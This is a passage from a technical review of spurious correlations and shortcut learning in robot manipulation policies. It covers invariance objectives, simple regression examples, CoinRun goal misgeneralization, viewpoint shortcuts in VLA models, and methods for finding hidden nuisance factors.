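The improvement from 18% to 50% combines the effects of the real data and the objective. To separate them, Deng and Hanna point to the offline method, which used the same dataset as BIFROST and reached 28%. However, that method learned its policy from a fixed set of recordings, while BIFROST's policy could train in the simulator, so that training may explain part of the 22-point gap. In the block task, BIFROST's lead over separate adaptation is about 1.2 standard errors. Deng and Hanna did not compare BIFROST with domain randomization, which they consider a complementary method for cases without real data.

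Better evidence comes from a simulated navigation task in which only the formula for comparing predicted futures changed. When the formula compared only the averages of the two predictions instead of their full distributions, the return in the new simulator fell from 0.25 to 0.13, while the return in the training simulator rose slightly. The data and the learning algorithm were the same, so the objective must account for the drop, which is about 2.7 standard errors over ten runs.

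Alignment can also do harm. If a real gripper catches an object and the simulated one drops it, the two histories no longer lead to the same outcomes, but the loss still pulls their encodings together, which can remove information the policy needs about whether the gripper is holding the object. Deng and Hanna name this as a limitation for grasping and insertion. An invariance objective poses the same danger to adaptation.

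### Separating the task from its appearance

The best-controlled comparison comes from VLA models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, first train two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give the same output for two versions of a clip that differ in viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The domain encoder learns to give the same output for different clips with the same visual changes. A further loss penalizes information shared between the two outputs.

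The robot policy then learns to predict the task encoder's outputs for the next few frames, which is the "latent lookahead" of the title. The policy also uses a representation of the current image, and another loss discourages that representation from containing what the domain encoder detects.

To test the policy, Kim and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into the final stage of training, showing five simulated tasks only from the left and five others only from the right. At test time, they swapped the viewpoints. A policy that chooses tasks by viewpoint then performs one from the wrong group, and the last column of the table shows how often this happened.

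| Training | Success, original views | Success, swapped views | Wrong task for the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| imitation with augmented data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| augmented data and ordinary future prediction | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| invariance objectives without lookahead | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| full method | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The augmented data improved success from the original views but barely reduced the policy's reliance on the shortcut. The invariance objectives nearly eliminated that reliance, even without lookahead. Lookahead did help the policy carry out the tasks from familiar views.

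This is strong evidence for the objective, but the augmentation varied the views only in an earlier dataset, and the final training data still linked every task to one side. According to the intervention account, randomization should fail here because it never broke that link. The comparison therefore shows that an invariance learned from one dataset can carry over to another in which the shortcut remains. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the objective beats randomizing the viewpoint in the final data, which a designer could do in a simulator by rendering every task from both sides.

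A second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes the camera, lighting, background and image noise, with no deliberate shortcut in the training data. The full method averaged 69.1% success over these four kinds of change, while imitation learning on the same augmented data averaged 38.2%. On unchanged scenes, they scored 81.6% and 82.0%. The gap of about 31 points under these changes therefore came from how the method used the data, including its separately trained encoders, which took 273 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor.

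The gains are limited to changes in appearance. OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest existing model in the comparison, averaged 57.7% on the four visual changes, but averaged across all seven kinds of change in the benchmark, it outperformed the new method, 55.8% to 50.8%. When the wording of the instructions changed, the new method succeeded only 2.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Without a matching figure for imitation on augmented data, we can't tell whether the objective caused this weakness or the underlying model already had it.

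Kim and colleagues also tested a real arm, after further training on 50 real demonstrations per task. In training, red targets had always appeared with a left-hand view and blue targets with a right-hand one. When the pairing was reversed, ordinary imitation followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials, and the full method did so in 80.2%. A version whose objective used the current task encoding instead of a future one reached 83.3%. Neither of the two invariant versions ever chose the target that had been paired with that viewpoint in training. The imitation baseline had no augmented data this time, so the full method's 50-point gain combines the effects of the augmented data and the objective.

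## What happens to spurious features that training never varied?

Every training set leaves something fixed. A designer who randomizes tables, lamps and cameras may still give every simulated robot the same grey gripper, and people who record demonstrations on real robots usually vary even less. Kim and colleagues' objective could weaken the link between viewpoint and task because an earlier dataset had varied the viewpoint. If no dataset varies a feature independently, its effect depends on whether, during training, it stayed constant, always agreed with the target, or changed only when some part of the task changed.

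### Three small regressions

Linear regression is simple enough to work out each case by hand. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the least-norm solution.

Suppose the target is y = x₁ + 1, and the brightness of the wall, x₂, equals 1 in every training example. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Fitting the data requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ + b = 1, but w₂ and the intercept b can each take any value that satisfies this sum. The least-norm solution sets both to ½. In a building where x₂ = 3, the model then predicts x₁ + 2, which is too high by 1.

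This error depends on how x₂ represents brightness. If x₂ were the difference from the usual brightness, it would be 0 throughout training, its least-norm weight would be 0, and the new building would cause no error. If training started from a random weight, that weight would never change, because it has no effect on the loss when x₂ is always 0. The training rooms are the same in all three versions, so the data alone don't determine what happens in a new room.

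Suppose that x₁ is the position of a mug and x₂ is the position of a coaster that lies under it throughout training, so x₂ = x₁. The target is y = x₁. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, and the least-norm solution is (½, ½). If someone then moves the coaster to the mirror-image position, so that x₂ = −x₁, the least-norm model predicts 0 and the arm reaches for the middle of the table.

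A more prominent cue gets more of the weight. If the model's input for the coaster were ten times as large, with x₂ = 10x₁, the least-norm weights would be 1/101 and 10/101, and the coaster would supply 99% of the prediction. If someone then moved the coaster to the mirror-image position, the model would predict −0.98x₁ instead of x₁.

For a feature that changes with part of the task, suppose that two objects stand at −1 and +1, with a small random displacement p that shifts both of them. The instruction u names the left object (−1) or the right one (+1), so the hand should go to y = u + p. In training, the camera stands on the left whenever the instruction names the left object, and on the right otherwise. If v is the side of the camera, v = u throughout, and the least-norm solution is

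$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v + p$$

When the camera and the instruction disagree, the model predicts p. The arm adjusts correctly for the displacement but reaches for a point midway between the two objects. Unlike the coaster, the camera's side can't replace everything the policy has to observe, so a policy that uses this shortcut still responds sensibly to much of the scene.

### Why an invariance objective cannot help

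In the coaster example, adding an invariance objective changes nothing. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives zero error in every training environment. Each such predictor is therefore optimal in all of them, as invariant risk minimization requires, and its losses are equal across environments, so a penalty on their variance is also zero. The coaster's relation to the target may not hold at deployment, but in the training data it is as invariant as the mug's.

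More environments don't help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues require more environments than unstable features, but they also assume that those features relate to the label differently in each environment. A thousand simulated kitchens with a coaster under every mug are therefore no better than one. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' content-style theorem, content is whatever never differs within a pair of images, so a coaster that never moves without the mug counts as content, as does a wall that never changes colour.

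An objective can resolve the ambiguity only if it contains information that the data lack, such as the designer's knowledge that coasters don't matter.

### Protection only in the directions that training moved

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, make the limits of training variation precise for linear models. An anchor A is a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the building or the batch that each example came from. Their method minimizes

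$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I - P_A)(Y - X^{\top} b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A (Y - X^{\top} b)\big)^2\big]$$

where $P_A$ extracts the part of the prediction error that the anchor explains. With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ adds a penalty for errors that differ systematically between buildings.

They prove that the expression equals the worst squared error over a certain set of shifts. A shift v adds a fixed amount to each variable, and the set contains every v that satisfies

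$$v v^{\top} \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[A A^{\top}]\, M^{\top}$$

The matrix M records how strongly the anchor moves each variable. With a single anchor, the condition requires a shift to move the variables in the same proportions as the anchor did, and by at most √γ times the anchor's typical strength. With γ = 9, the protection covers shifts three times as large as those in training. If the anchor never moved a variable, v must be zero for that variable, whatever the value of γ.

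Strengthening the penalty can even make a model rely more on a feature that never moved. Suppose that a regression estimates a mug's position Y from the brightness of the table, X₁, and of the wall, X₂. In the training rooms both happen to rise with the mug's position:

$$X_1 = Y + A + \varepsilon_1 \qquad\qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

All the variables on the right are independent and have a variance of 1. The anchor, A, changes the table but not the wall. Ordinary regression gives the table a weight of 0.2 and the wall a weight of 0.4. As γ grows, the table's weight falls to 0 and the wall's rises to 0.5. The results table shows the mean squared errors.

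| Conditions | Ordinary regression | Very large γ |
|---|---|---|
| as in training | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| every table 4 units brighter | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| every wall 4 units brighter | 2.96 | 4.50 |

The penalty works as intended for tables but makes the model worse with new walls. This is consistent with Akbar and colleagues' proof that, in their linear model, this kind of penalty never increases the causal excess risk. Here that risk falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but all the remaining risk comes from the wall.

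Even when a predictor is protected against shifts in the right direction, it can do worse than ordinary regression if deployment differs only slightly from training. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a predictor that uses the true causal coefficient has a squared error of 5 however far the input shifts. Ordinary regression has an error of about 3.2 without a shift, and its error doesn't exceed 5 until the shift is twice as large as those in training.

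### When a few kinds of change are enough

A designer doesn't always have to produce every possible variation. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a causal feature g(X) of the input X and independent noise together determine the target. A causal invariant transformation is an edit T that leaves this feature unchanged, so g(T(x)) = g(x) for every input x.

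They call a collection of such edits a causal essential set if a sequence of them can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature. They prove that, among predictors whose output doesn't change under any edit in the set, the one with the lowest loss is optimal in the worst case across all domains with the same causal mechanism. Data from a single domain are enough to find this predictor.

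For example, a simulator with 10 tables, 10 lamps and 10 walls can render 1,000 combinations. Swapping one table, lamp or wall at a time can turn any combination into any other, so if a predictor's output stays the same under each single swap in every scene, it also stays the same under any combination of swaps. But if the designer never swaps the walls, no sequence of swaps connects two scenes with different walls, and the theorem does not imply that the predictor will give the same answer in both.

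The theorem requires the predictor to ignore the edits on all inputs, but the training procedure only compares training images with their edited copies. Wang and colleagues point out that repeating a one-degree rotation produces every rotation. But if all the training images are upright, the procedure compares 0° with 1° and never 1° with 2°, so its comparisons don't extend past 1°.

A long chain of edits can also connect inputs that need different answers. Wang and colleagues list rotation among the edits that preserve the meaning of a handwritten digit, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

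Their experiment used a ten-class version of the coloured digits. In training, each digit had its own two ink colours and two background colours, but the test colours were random. Every method trained on the coloured digits and their greyscale originals. Pooled training was 13.3% accurate in the test, invariant risk minimization 15.8%, and the best of the other existing methods 28.1%. Wang and colleagues' method, which penalizes a model for giving different outputs for a coloured digit and its original, reached 96.9%.

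The greyscale digits did not help pooled training much, probably because a network can use colour when it is present and shape when it is not. The penalty rules out this strategy. Removing colour does not form a causal essential set, since repeating it never turns a red 3 into a blue one. It works anyway because both become the same grey 3, so the formal condition is sufficient but not necessary.

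A second experiment trained a generative model to translate images between photos, paintings and cartoons, used the translations as edits, and tested on sketches. Pooled training on the original images reached 79.3% accuracy. Adding the translated images to pooled training raised this to 80.5%, and penalizing differences between the outputs for an image and its translations gave 84.7%. None of the edits produced a sketch, so learning to ignore some changes of style helped with another, though only by a few points.

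### A coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun is a reinforcement learning example of a feature that always agrees with the target in training. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained only on levels with the coin against the wall at the right end, so going to the end of the level earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agent often missed it and continued to the end.

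The coin often lies on the agent's path, so picking it up doesn't show that the agent was looking for it. The paper estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would pick it up by accident, and the trained agent picked it up somewhat more often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found a similar small difference. After training on 100,000 levels, its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. With so many test levels, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the later paper notes that the trained agent may have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

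Varying the coin's position reduces the problem, even when the variation is incomplete. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. Agents trained with a larger share ignored the coin less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

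The second result fits the intervention account better than the coverage account. No training level had a coin in its left four-fifths, so coverage gives no guarantee there. But putting the coin even a short distance before the wall is enough to separate the two goals, because an agent that jumps over the coin on the way to the end loses the reward.

### Robot datasets collected in separate pieces

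Large collections of robot demonstrations contain many features that change only with the task, because different laboratories record different tasks in different rooms. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million episodes. Of its 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

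To measure the problem, they treat the relevant factors u (such as the instruction and the object's position) and the irrelevant factors v (such as the viewpoint) as random variables. Each of two equally large sub-datasets has its own values of u and v, with no overlap, and within each sub-dataset u and v are independent. The measure is normalized mutual information, which is 0 when v carries no information about u and 1 when each determines the other:

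$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{2\,I(u, v)}{H(u) + H(v)} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

H is entropy, the average amount of information in bits, and C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets.

Because the values don't overlap, v reveals which sub-dataset an example came from and nothing more about u. This is one bit of information, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u in the whole collection is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus one bit for the choice between them. The same is true of v, so the denominator is C/2 + 2.

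If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the measure falls to 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within the sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation. However, the mutual information is still one bit, so the viewpoint predicts the group of tasks as reliably as before. But a policy can no longer select the task by viewpoint alone and has to use the instruction to choose among the four tasks in the group.

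They also claim an upper bound for sub-datasets that overlap:

$$\bar{I}(u, v) \leq 1 - \frac{C}{C + (4 - C_{\text{interleave}})}$$

When both sub-datasets contain every task and every viewpoint, $C_{\text{interleave}}$ reaches 4 and the bound is zero, which can't be right in general. Suppose one laboratory records the left-hand task 90% of the time and, independently, uses the left camera 90% of the time, while another does each 10% of the time, also independently. Each laboratory uses both tasks and both cameras, but in the combined data the camera matches the task in 82% of episodes, and the normalized mutual information is 0.32. To break the correlation, the sub-datasets need similar frequencies as well as shared values.

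The experiments are more convincing than the bound. Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate. Each sub-dataset had its own range of viewpoints and its own starting positions for the bowl, and the researchers swapped the viewpoints at test time. They trained three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions, and two VLA models, MiniVLA and π0.

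Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies, as did bringing the two ranges closer together. The policies had relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded, but with these changes they sometimes did. More starting positions per sub-dataset helped the two VLA models but not Diffusion Policy. The researchers had searched for viewpoints where behaviour changed from robust to shortcut-reliant, so the results show which changes help but not how much variation a typical dataset needs.

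Adding viewpoints can make a dataset worse if the viewpoint depends on the task, so counting viewpoints alone can mislead a designer. When each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint, instead of all ten sharing two, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test fell to zero. If the tasks are equally common and each of the two original viewpoints covered five of them, the viewpoint originally carried 1 bit of information about the task. With ten viewpoints it carries 3.3 bits, enough to identify the task completely.

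### Repairing the link with a third object

Xing and colleagues then reproduced this problem on a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, all from the right. Both bags were always on the table. After training, π0 often reached for the bag paired with the current camera in the demonstrations, even when the instruction named the other bag.

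They tried two fixes. One added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The other used a generative model to redraw each image from the opposite camera's viewpoint. People watched the test videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0 for none, and 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour, such as reaching for a point between the two objects.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with the cameras swapped |
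|---|---|---|
| two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| with a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| with each image redrawn from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The first repair raised successes from 4 to 15 out of 20 across the two swapped conditions, with ten trials in each. Chance is unlikely to explain that improvement, but it could easily explain the difference between the two repairs.

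The success of the third object is surprising on the intervention account, because the new demonstrations didn't break the original link. The tissue bag was still the target only from the left, and the snack bag only from the right. A policy could fit all the data by following the instruction when it named the third object and relying on the camera view otherwise. The training data allowed this rule but favored the simpler one of always following the instruction, and π0 evidently didn't learn the more complicated rule.

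### Robustness to one change and not another

If learning to ignore one nuisance taught a policy to ignore nuisances in general, designers wouldn't need to vary everything. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that changes one aspect of a scene at a time, gives little support to that hope. Kim and colleagues report these success rates for models tested without any training on the benchmark's changes:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
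|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 2.2% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 12.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
| imitation with augmented data | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% |

A new background barely affects OpenVLA-OFT, but a new camera position makes it nearly useless. This may be partly because a policy can ignore the background but has to adjust to a new camera position.

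The last row shows the opposite pattern. This model had trained on augmented data that varied the viewpoint, so it handled new camera positions far better than the other four. It did the worst of the five on image noise, even though the augmented data also included degraded images. Varying a factor in an earlier stage of training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to it later.

In the tabletop experiments that randomized one factor at a time, randomizing a factor other than distractors likewise did little to protect policies against distractors. The tool-using language model is an exception, because it became more robust to runtime errors that were absent from its training.

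### The same data can produce different shortcuts

So far, whether a policy takes a shortcut has seemed to depend on the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) held the data fixed and changed the model. During training, two LIBERO tasks each had their own viewpoint. In another simulated task, a robot had to put a cube on a left or right mat, and the background colour always matched the side. For testing, they swapped the cues. The table shows how often each model attempted the task that the cue suggested, and how often it completed the one in the instruction.

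| Model | Viewpoint: wrong task | Viewpoint: success | Background: wrong task | Background: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison. The two models share an architecture and a vision-language network, but the part of the second model that produces actions started training from random weights. With the background cue, the model pretrained on other robot data never took the shortcut, while the model without that pretraining always did. A model can therefore be robust to a cue that its final training data never separated from the task.

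SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but completed the instructed task in only 10% of attempts or fewer. Pretraining also doesn't reliably prevent models from taking the shortcut. π0 and π0.5 are much larger than SmolVLA and were also pretrained on robot data, yet they took the shortcut almost every time. A version of SmolVLA built on the vision-language network with the best general benchmark scores also often took the shortcut.

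The strength of the cue also matters, as expected from the coaster regression. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired each side with a cup of a different colour. After they swapped the colours, SmolVLA successfully followed the instruction in 77.5% of trials and never took the shortcut. When a blue towel in the background had also marked one side in training, success fell to 47.5%, and the robot took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials.

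A preference for simple rules can help or hurt generalization. It probably helped π0 after the third object, but in CoinRun it favors the spurious rule, because going right is simpler than finding a coin. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn simpler and more variable features first, which could explain why a policy uses a large difference in viewpoint instead of a few changed words.

Gerigk and colleagues also tested a training method called task scrubbing. It adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the image features, while the image-processing part of the policy learns to make this harder. Because the visual evidence about the task keeps changing during training, the policy comes to rely on the instruction. In the swapped-viewpoint test, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. For π0.5, the method failed in one of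 three training runs and lowered average success with the original viewpoints from 66% to 45%.

These gains are consistent with the argument about invariance objectives. In the training data, the instruction and the viewpoint identify the task equally well, and task scrubbing favours the instruction because the designers know that it defines the task. The method needs a task label for every demonstration. It also needed some evidence from outside the training conditions, because the researchers chose the strength of the extra loss partly by measuring success with the cues swapped, which requires already knowing which cue to swap.

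## Can remaining spurious correlations be found before deployment?

Gerigk and colleagues had to know which cue to swap to tune task scrubbing, and most of the other remedies also need someone to name a feature to vary, edit or ignore. This limits the practical value of the intervention account, which advises designers to list the nuisance variables and randomize each one independently of the target. A critic can object that designers usually randomize the nuisances they think of, so the harmful ones are those nobody listed. Ilse and colleagues concede part of this, since their argument assumes that the edits change every feature the domain influences, and they admit that there is usually no way to check this in real applications.

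Several methods are meant to replace the designer's guesses with measurements. They differ in whether they require labelled domains, a simulator, real recordings or a trained policy.

### Letting a classifier choose the edits

Ilse and colleagues' selection algorithm starts from a list of ten ordinary image edits: changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, and two kinds of flip. It then takes three steps:

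1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each edit, apply it to the training set, train a classifier to identify which domain an image came from, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Select the edit with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others that are statistically indistinguishable from it.

If an edit makes the domains hard to tell apart, it has probably erased features that the domain influences. The algorithm requires a domain label for every image but no images from the test domain. The table shows accuracy in domains absent from training.

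| Images | Edits selected | Pooled training, no edits | Best competing method | Pooled training, selected edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotated digits | rotation | 85.7% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| coloured digits | hue, shifting | 17.1% | 68.7% | 74.1% |
| photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 73.4% | 74.9% |

On the coloured digits, the comparison favoured the competing method, V-REx, because its settings had been tuned on the test domain. In the last row, more than half of the improvement over pooled training came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Sketches have no colour, so a network that relies on colour does badly on them.

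The algorithm can only detect features that differ between the training domains. If every domain shows the same grey gripper, the gripper doesn't help the classifier, and the algorithm doesn't reward an edit that recolours it.

The classifier's remaining accuracy is also a poor measure of what the designer has missed. In the kitchen and workshop example, even if the edits make the table's colour completely random, a classifier could still identify the room 90% of the time, because the mug is usually on the left in kitchens and on the right in workshops. Hiding the mug would lower this accuracy, but it would also remove information the policy needs. The algorithm can therefore rank the listed edits, but it can't show that the list is complete.

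### Testing each variable in a simulator

*Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation Policies* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses interventions to find which variables a task depends on. Its method, CREST, needs a fast, approximate simulator in which every variable can be changed separately. CREST generates a scene and searches for controller settings that complete the task. It then changes one variable and repeats the same movement. If the movement now fails, the variable is relevant; otherwise, CREST treats it as irrelevant.

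One of the tasks was to stack one block on another while eight other blocks lay on the table. Each block was described by seven variables (two coordinates, an angle, a height and three colour values), for a total of 70. CREST kept five of them: the coordinates of the two blocks to be stacked and the height of the lower one. Lee and colleagues then trained policies that received only these five variables and compared them with a policy that received all 70.

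During this training, the blocks' colours came from only half of the colour range. The middle columns of the table show how many of ten trained policies worked in a more detailed simulator without further training. The last column shows how often a policy stacked the block in ten attempts on a real robot.

| Policy inputs | Familiar colours | Colours from the other half | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
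| all 70 variables | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| five variables, one network | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| five variables, a separate network for each controller setting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The numbers are small, but none of the policies with all 70 inputs worked immediately with unfamiliar colours, even though the training colours varied and colour had no effect on the correct movement. Randomizing colour over part of its range hadn't taught these policies to ignore it over the rest.

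CREST has two demanding requirements. The scene description must list colour separately from position, but a camera records both in the same pixels, so a policy that works from images can't simply drop the colour inputs. The simulator must also include every variable that will vary at deployment, which assumes that no nuisance variable has been left out.

In Lee and colleagues' other task, opening a crate, CREST reduced 80 variables to the six that determine the geometry of the movement. The approximate simulator didn't model forces, so the crate's stiffness was not among the 80, and no intervention in that simulator could have revealed that stiffness mattered. In the detailed simulator, the policy with one network and six inputs needed an average of 3.2 further training updates for a light crate and 16.4 for a stiff one. That was still fewer than the 27.3 that the policy with all 80 inputs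 needed for the stiff crate.

### Comparing the simulator with real recordings

Real recordings can reveal a mismatch that nobody anticipated. In *What Went Wrong?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use them to identify the simulator settings responsible. In their air-hockey task, a robot arm must hit a puck into a second puck so that the second one bounces off a wall and around an obstacle to reach a goal. The simulator has 64 adjustable settings, including friction, damping, camera offset and lighting.

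Their method, COMPASS, runs a policy on the real table and in many randomized versions of the simulator. For each puck, it measures how far the simulated path departs from the real one. A network f then learns to predict these differences, d, from the simulator settings ε and the actions a by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert f(\epsilon^m, a^m; G_\psi) - d^m \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert \psi \rVert_p^p$$

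Here M is the number of comparisons, and G is a causal graph with possible arrows from each of the 64 settings to each of the two pucks. The numbers ψ give the strength of each arrow. The second term penalizes arrows, so the network keeps only those that improve its predictions. COMPASS stops randomizing settings that have no arrow, adjusts the others to reduce the predicted difference, and then repeats the process.

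The real table had a fan that lifted the pucks, and the researchers tested the policies at two fan speeds. At the low speed, policies trained in the original simulator never succeeded. The success rate was 39% when the simulator was adjusted with an established method and 80% when it was adjusted with COMPASS. At the high speed, the three rates were 20%, 47% and 75%, respectively. Each rate is an average over five policies with ten attempts each. COMPASS's lead over the established method is about 2.7 standard errors at the low speed but only 1.3 at the high speed.

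The graph is easier to interpret than a list of adjusted settings, but it covers only the movements the robot tried. In a test between two simulators, the right wall's damping was the only wall damping with an arrow, because the pucks rarely hit the other walls hard. A policy that later bounced pucks off the left wall would depend on that wall's damping, which has no arrow in the graph.

The graph can also point to the wrong setting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues warn that settings may be coupled, so that different combinations produce similar paths. If a real puck stops too soon, for example, more friction and more damping might both explain it. The fan's uneven lift is a harder case because the simulator didn't model it. The recordings can show an error, but COMPASS can only attribute it to one of the 64 settings. BIFROST's paired recordings also show differences between simulation and reality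 without identifying their causes.

COMPASS compares the paths of objects, so it doesn't test for visual shortcuts. For example, a lamp may change what a camera-based policy does even though it doesn't change where a puck slides.

Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, need much less real data because they assume that the causal graph from the simulator is already correct. In their graph, the time and place influence how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles influence the robot's speed, and speed influences battery use. They learned these arrows from an hour of simulated data for each of two scenarios, a poster session and a buffet. In the real building, they kept the arrows and re-estimated only the probabilities, by counting:

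$$\hat{P}(x \mid \text{causes}) = \frac{\text{observations with } x \text{ and these causes}}{\text{observations with these causes}}$$

The counts came from two minutes of observation per scenario, with 20 volunteers acting as the crowd. The robot then took longer routes around the crowds and reached all 10 waypoints in one scenario and all 9 in the other. A standard shortest-path planner reached 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 before it aborted.

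This shows that the system can run on a real robot, but it is weak evidence for keeping the graph. The shortest-path planner didn't predict crowds, and Castri and colleagues leave repeated trials to future work. They also report no real-robot trial with the old probabilities or a different graph.

Updating the probabilities with new counts doesn't add a missing arrow to the causal graph. If the crowd also depended on the weather, for example, two minutes of data from a dry day would give the wrong probabilities for a wet one. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would have to relearn the graph if an unmodelled physical factor mattered or if people behaved in a new way, such as deliberately blocking the robot.

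### Changing one factor at a time

None of these methods examines what a trained policy has learned. The simplest way to do that is to change one factor, keep the policy and the rest of the scene the same, and observe whether the robot's behaviour changes. LIBERO-Plus used this approach to show that OpenVLA-OFT could handle new backgrounds but not new camera positions. A simulator suits such tests because it can repeat an episode exactly, apart from the chosen change.

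A fall in success can have causes other than a shortcut. SmolVLA usually failed when the viewpoints were swapped, although it never took the shortcut. The researcher also needs to record what the robot did when it failed. If a factor such as table height changes, the robot's movement should change too, so an unchanged movement is a warning sign.

Gerigk and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't require running the robot. Suppose that a policy learned task A from the left viewpoint and task B from the right. The test gives it an image from the right with the instruction for task A, and takes the network's internal representation h just before it produces an action. It then measures

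$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert_2 - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert_2}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert_2}$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average representation of training examples from task A, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for task B. The task B examples share the image's viewpoint. A positive "action margin" m means the policy is closer to following the viewpoint than the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the rank correlation between the action margin and the actual rate of shortcuts was 0.83.

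The test can reuse training images because it changes only the instruction. In principle, it could therefore detect reliance on a visual cue nobody has listed, though it wouldn't identify the cue. Both tasks must be possible in both scenes, since a policy can't pick up an object that isn't there. The test can't find a shortcut within a single task, such as reaching for the coaster under a mug.

Changing factors one at a time can miss a shortcut that relies on several cues. Suppose the table, the wall and the lamp all indicate the target's side in training, and the policy follows the majority. Changing any one of them has no effect, because the other two still indicate the correct side, but changing two makes the robot go the wrong way. CREST could overlook variables for the same reason. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since 20 factors that can each be changed or left alone give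 over a million. It takes fewer tests to change all the presumed nuisances together and, if the robot fails, narrow down the cause by changing smaller groups.

Even an exhaustive search in a simulator covers only the factors that the simulator can change. If the simulator has no setting for scratches on the gripper, the policy may pass every test and still depend on the gripper being unscratched.

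### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Another approach is to start from the robot's failures and look for the training data that caused them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes CUPID, a method that first appeared in *CUPID* (2025). It scores each demonstration by estimating how the policy's success would change if that demonstration had more weight in training.

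The estimated score for a demonstration is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{H} \sum_{t}\sum_{k} I_{i,t,k}$$

Here N is the number of test attempts by the trained policy, each with H steps. $R_i$ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and −1 if it failed. $I_{i,t,k}$ estimates how much more likely the policy became to act as it did at step t of attempt i because of training on step k of the demonstration. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if training on it made the robot's actions in failed attempts more likely. Computing the scores doesn't require retraining the policy for each demonstration, but it takes about as much computation as training the policy once.

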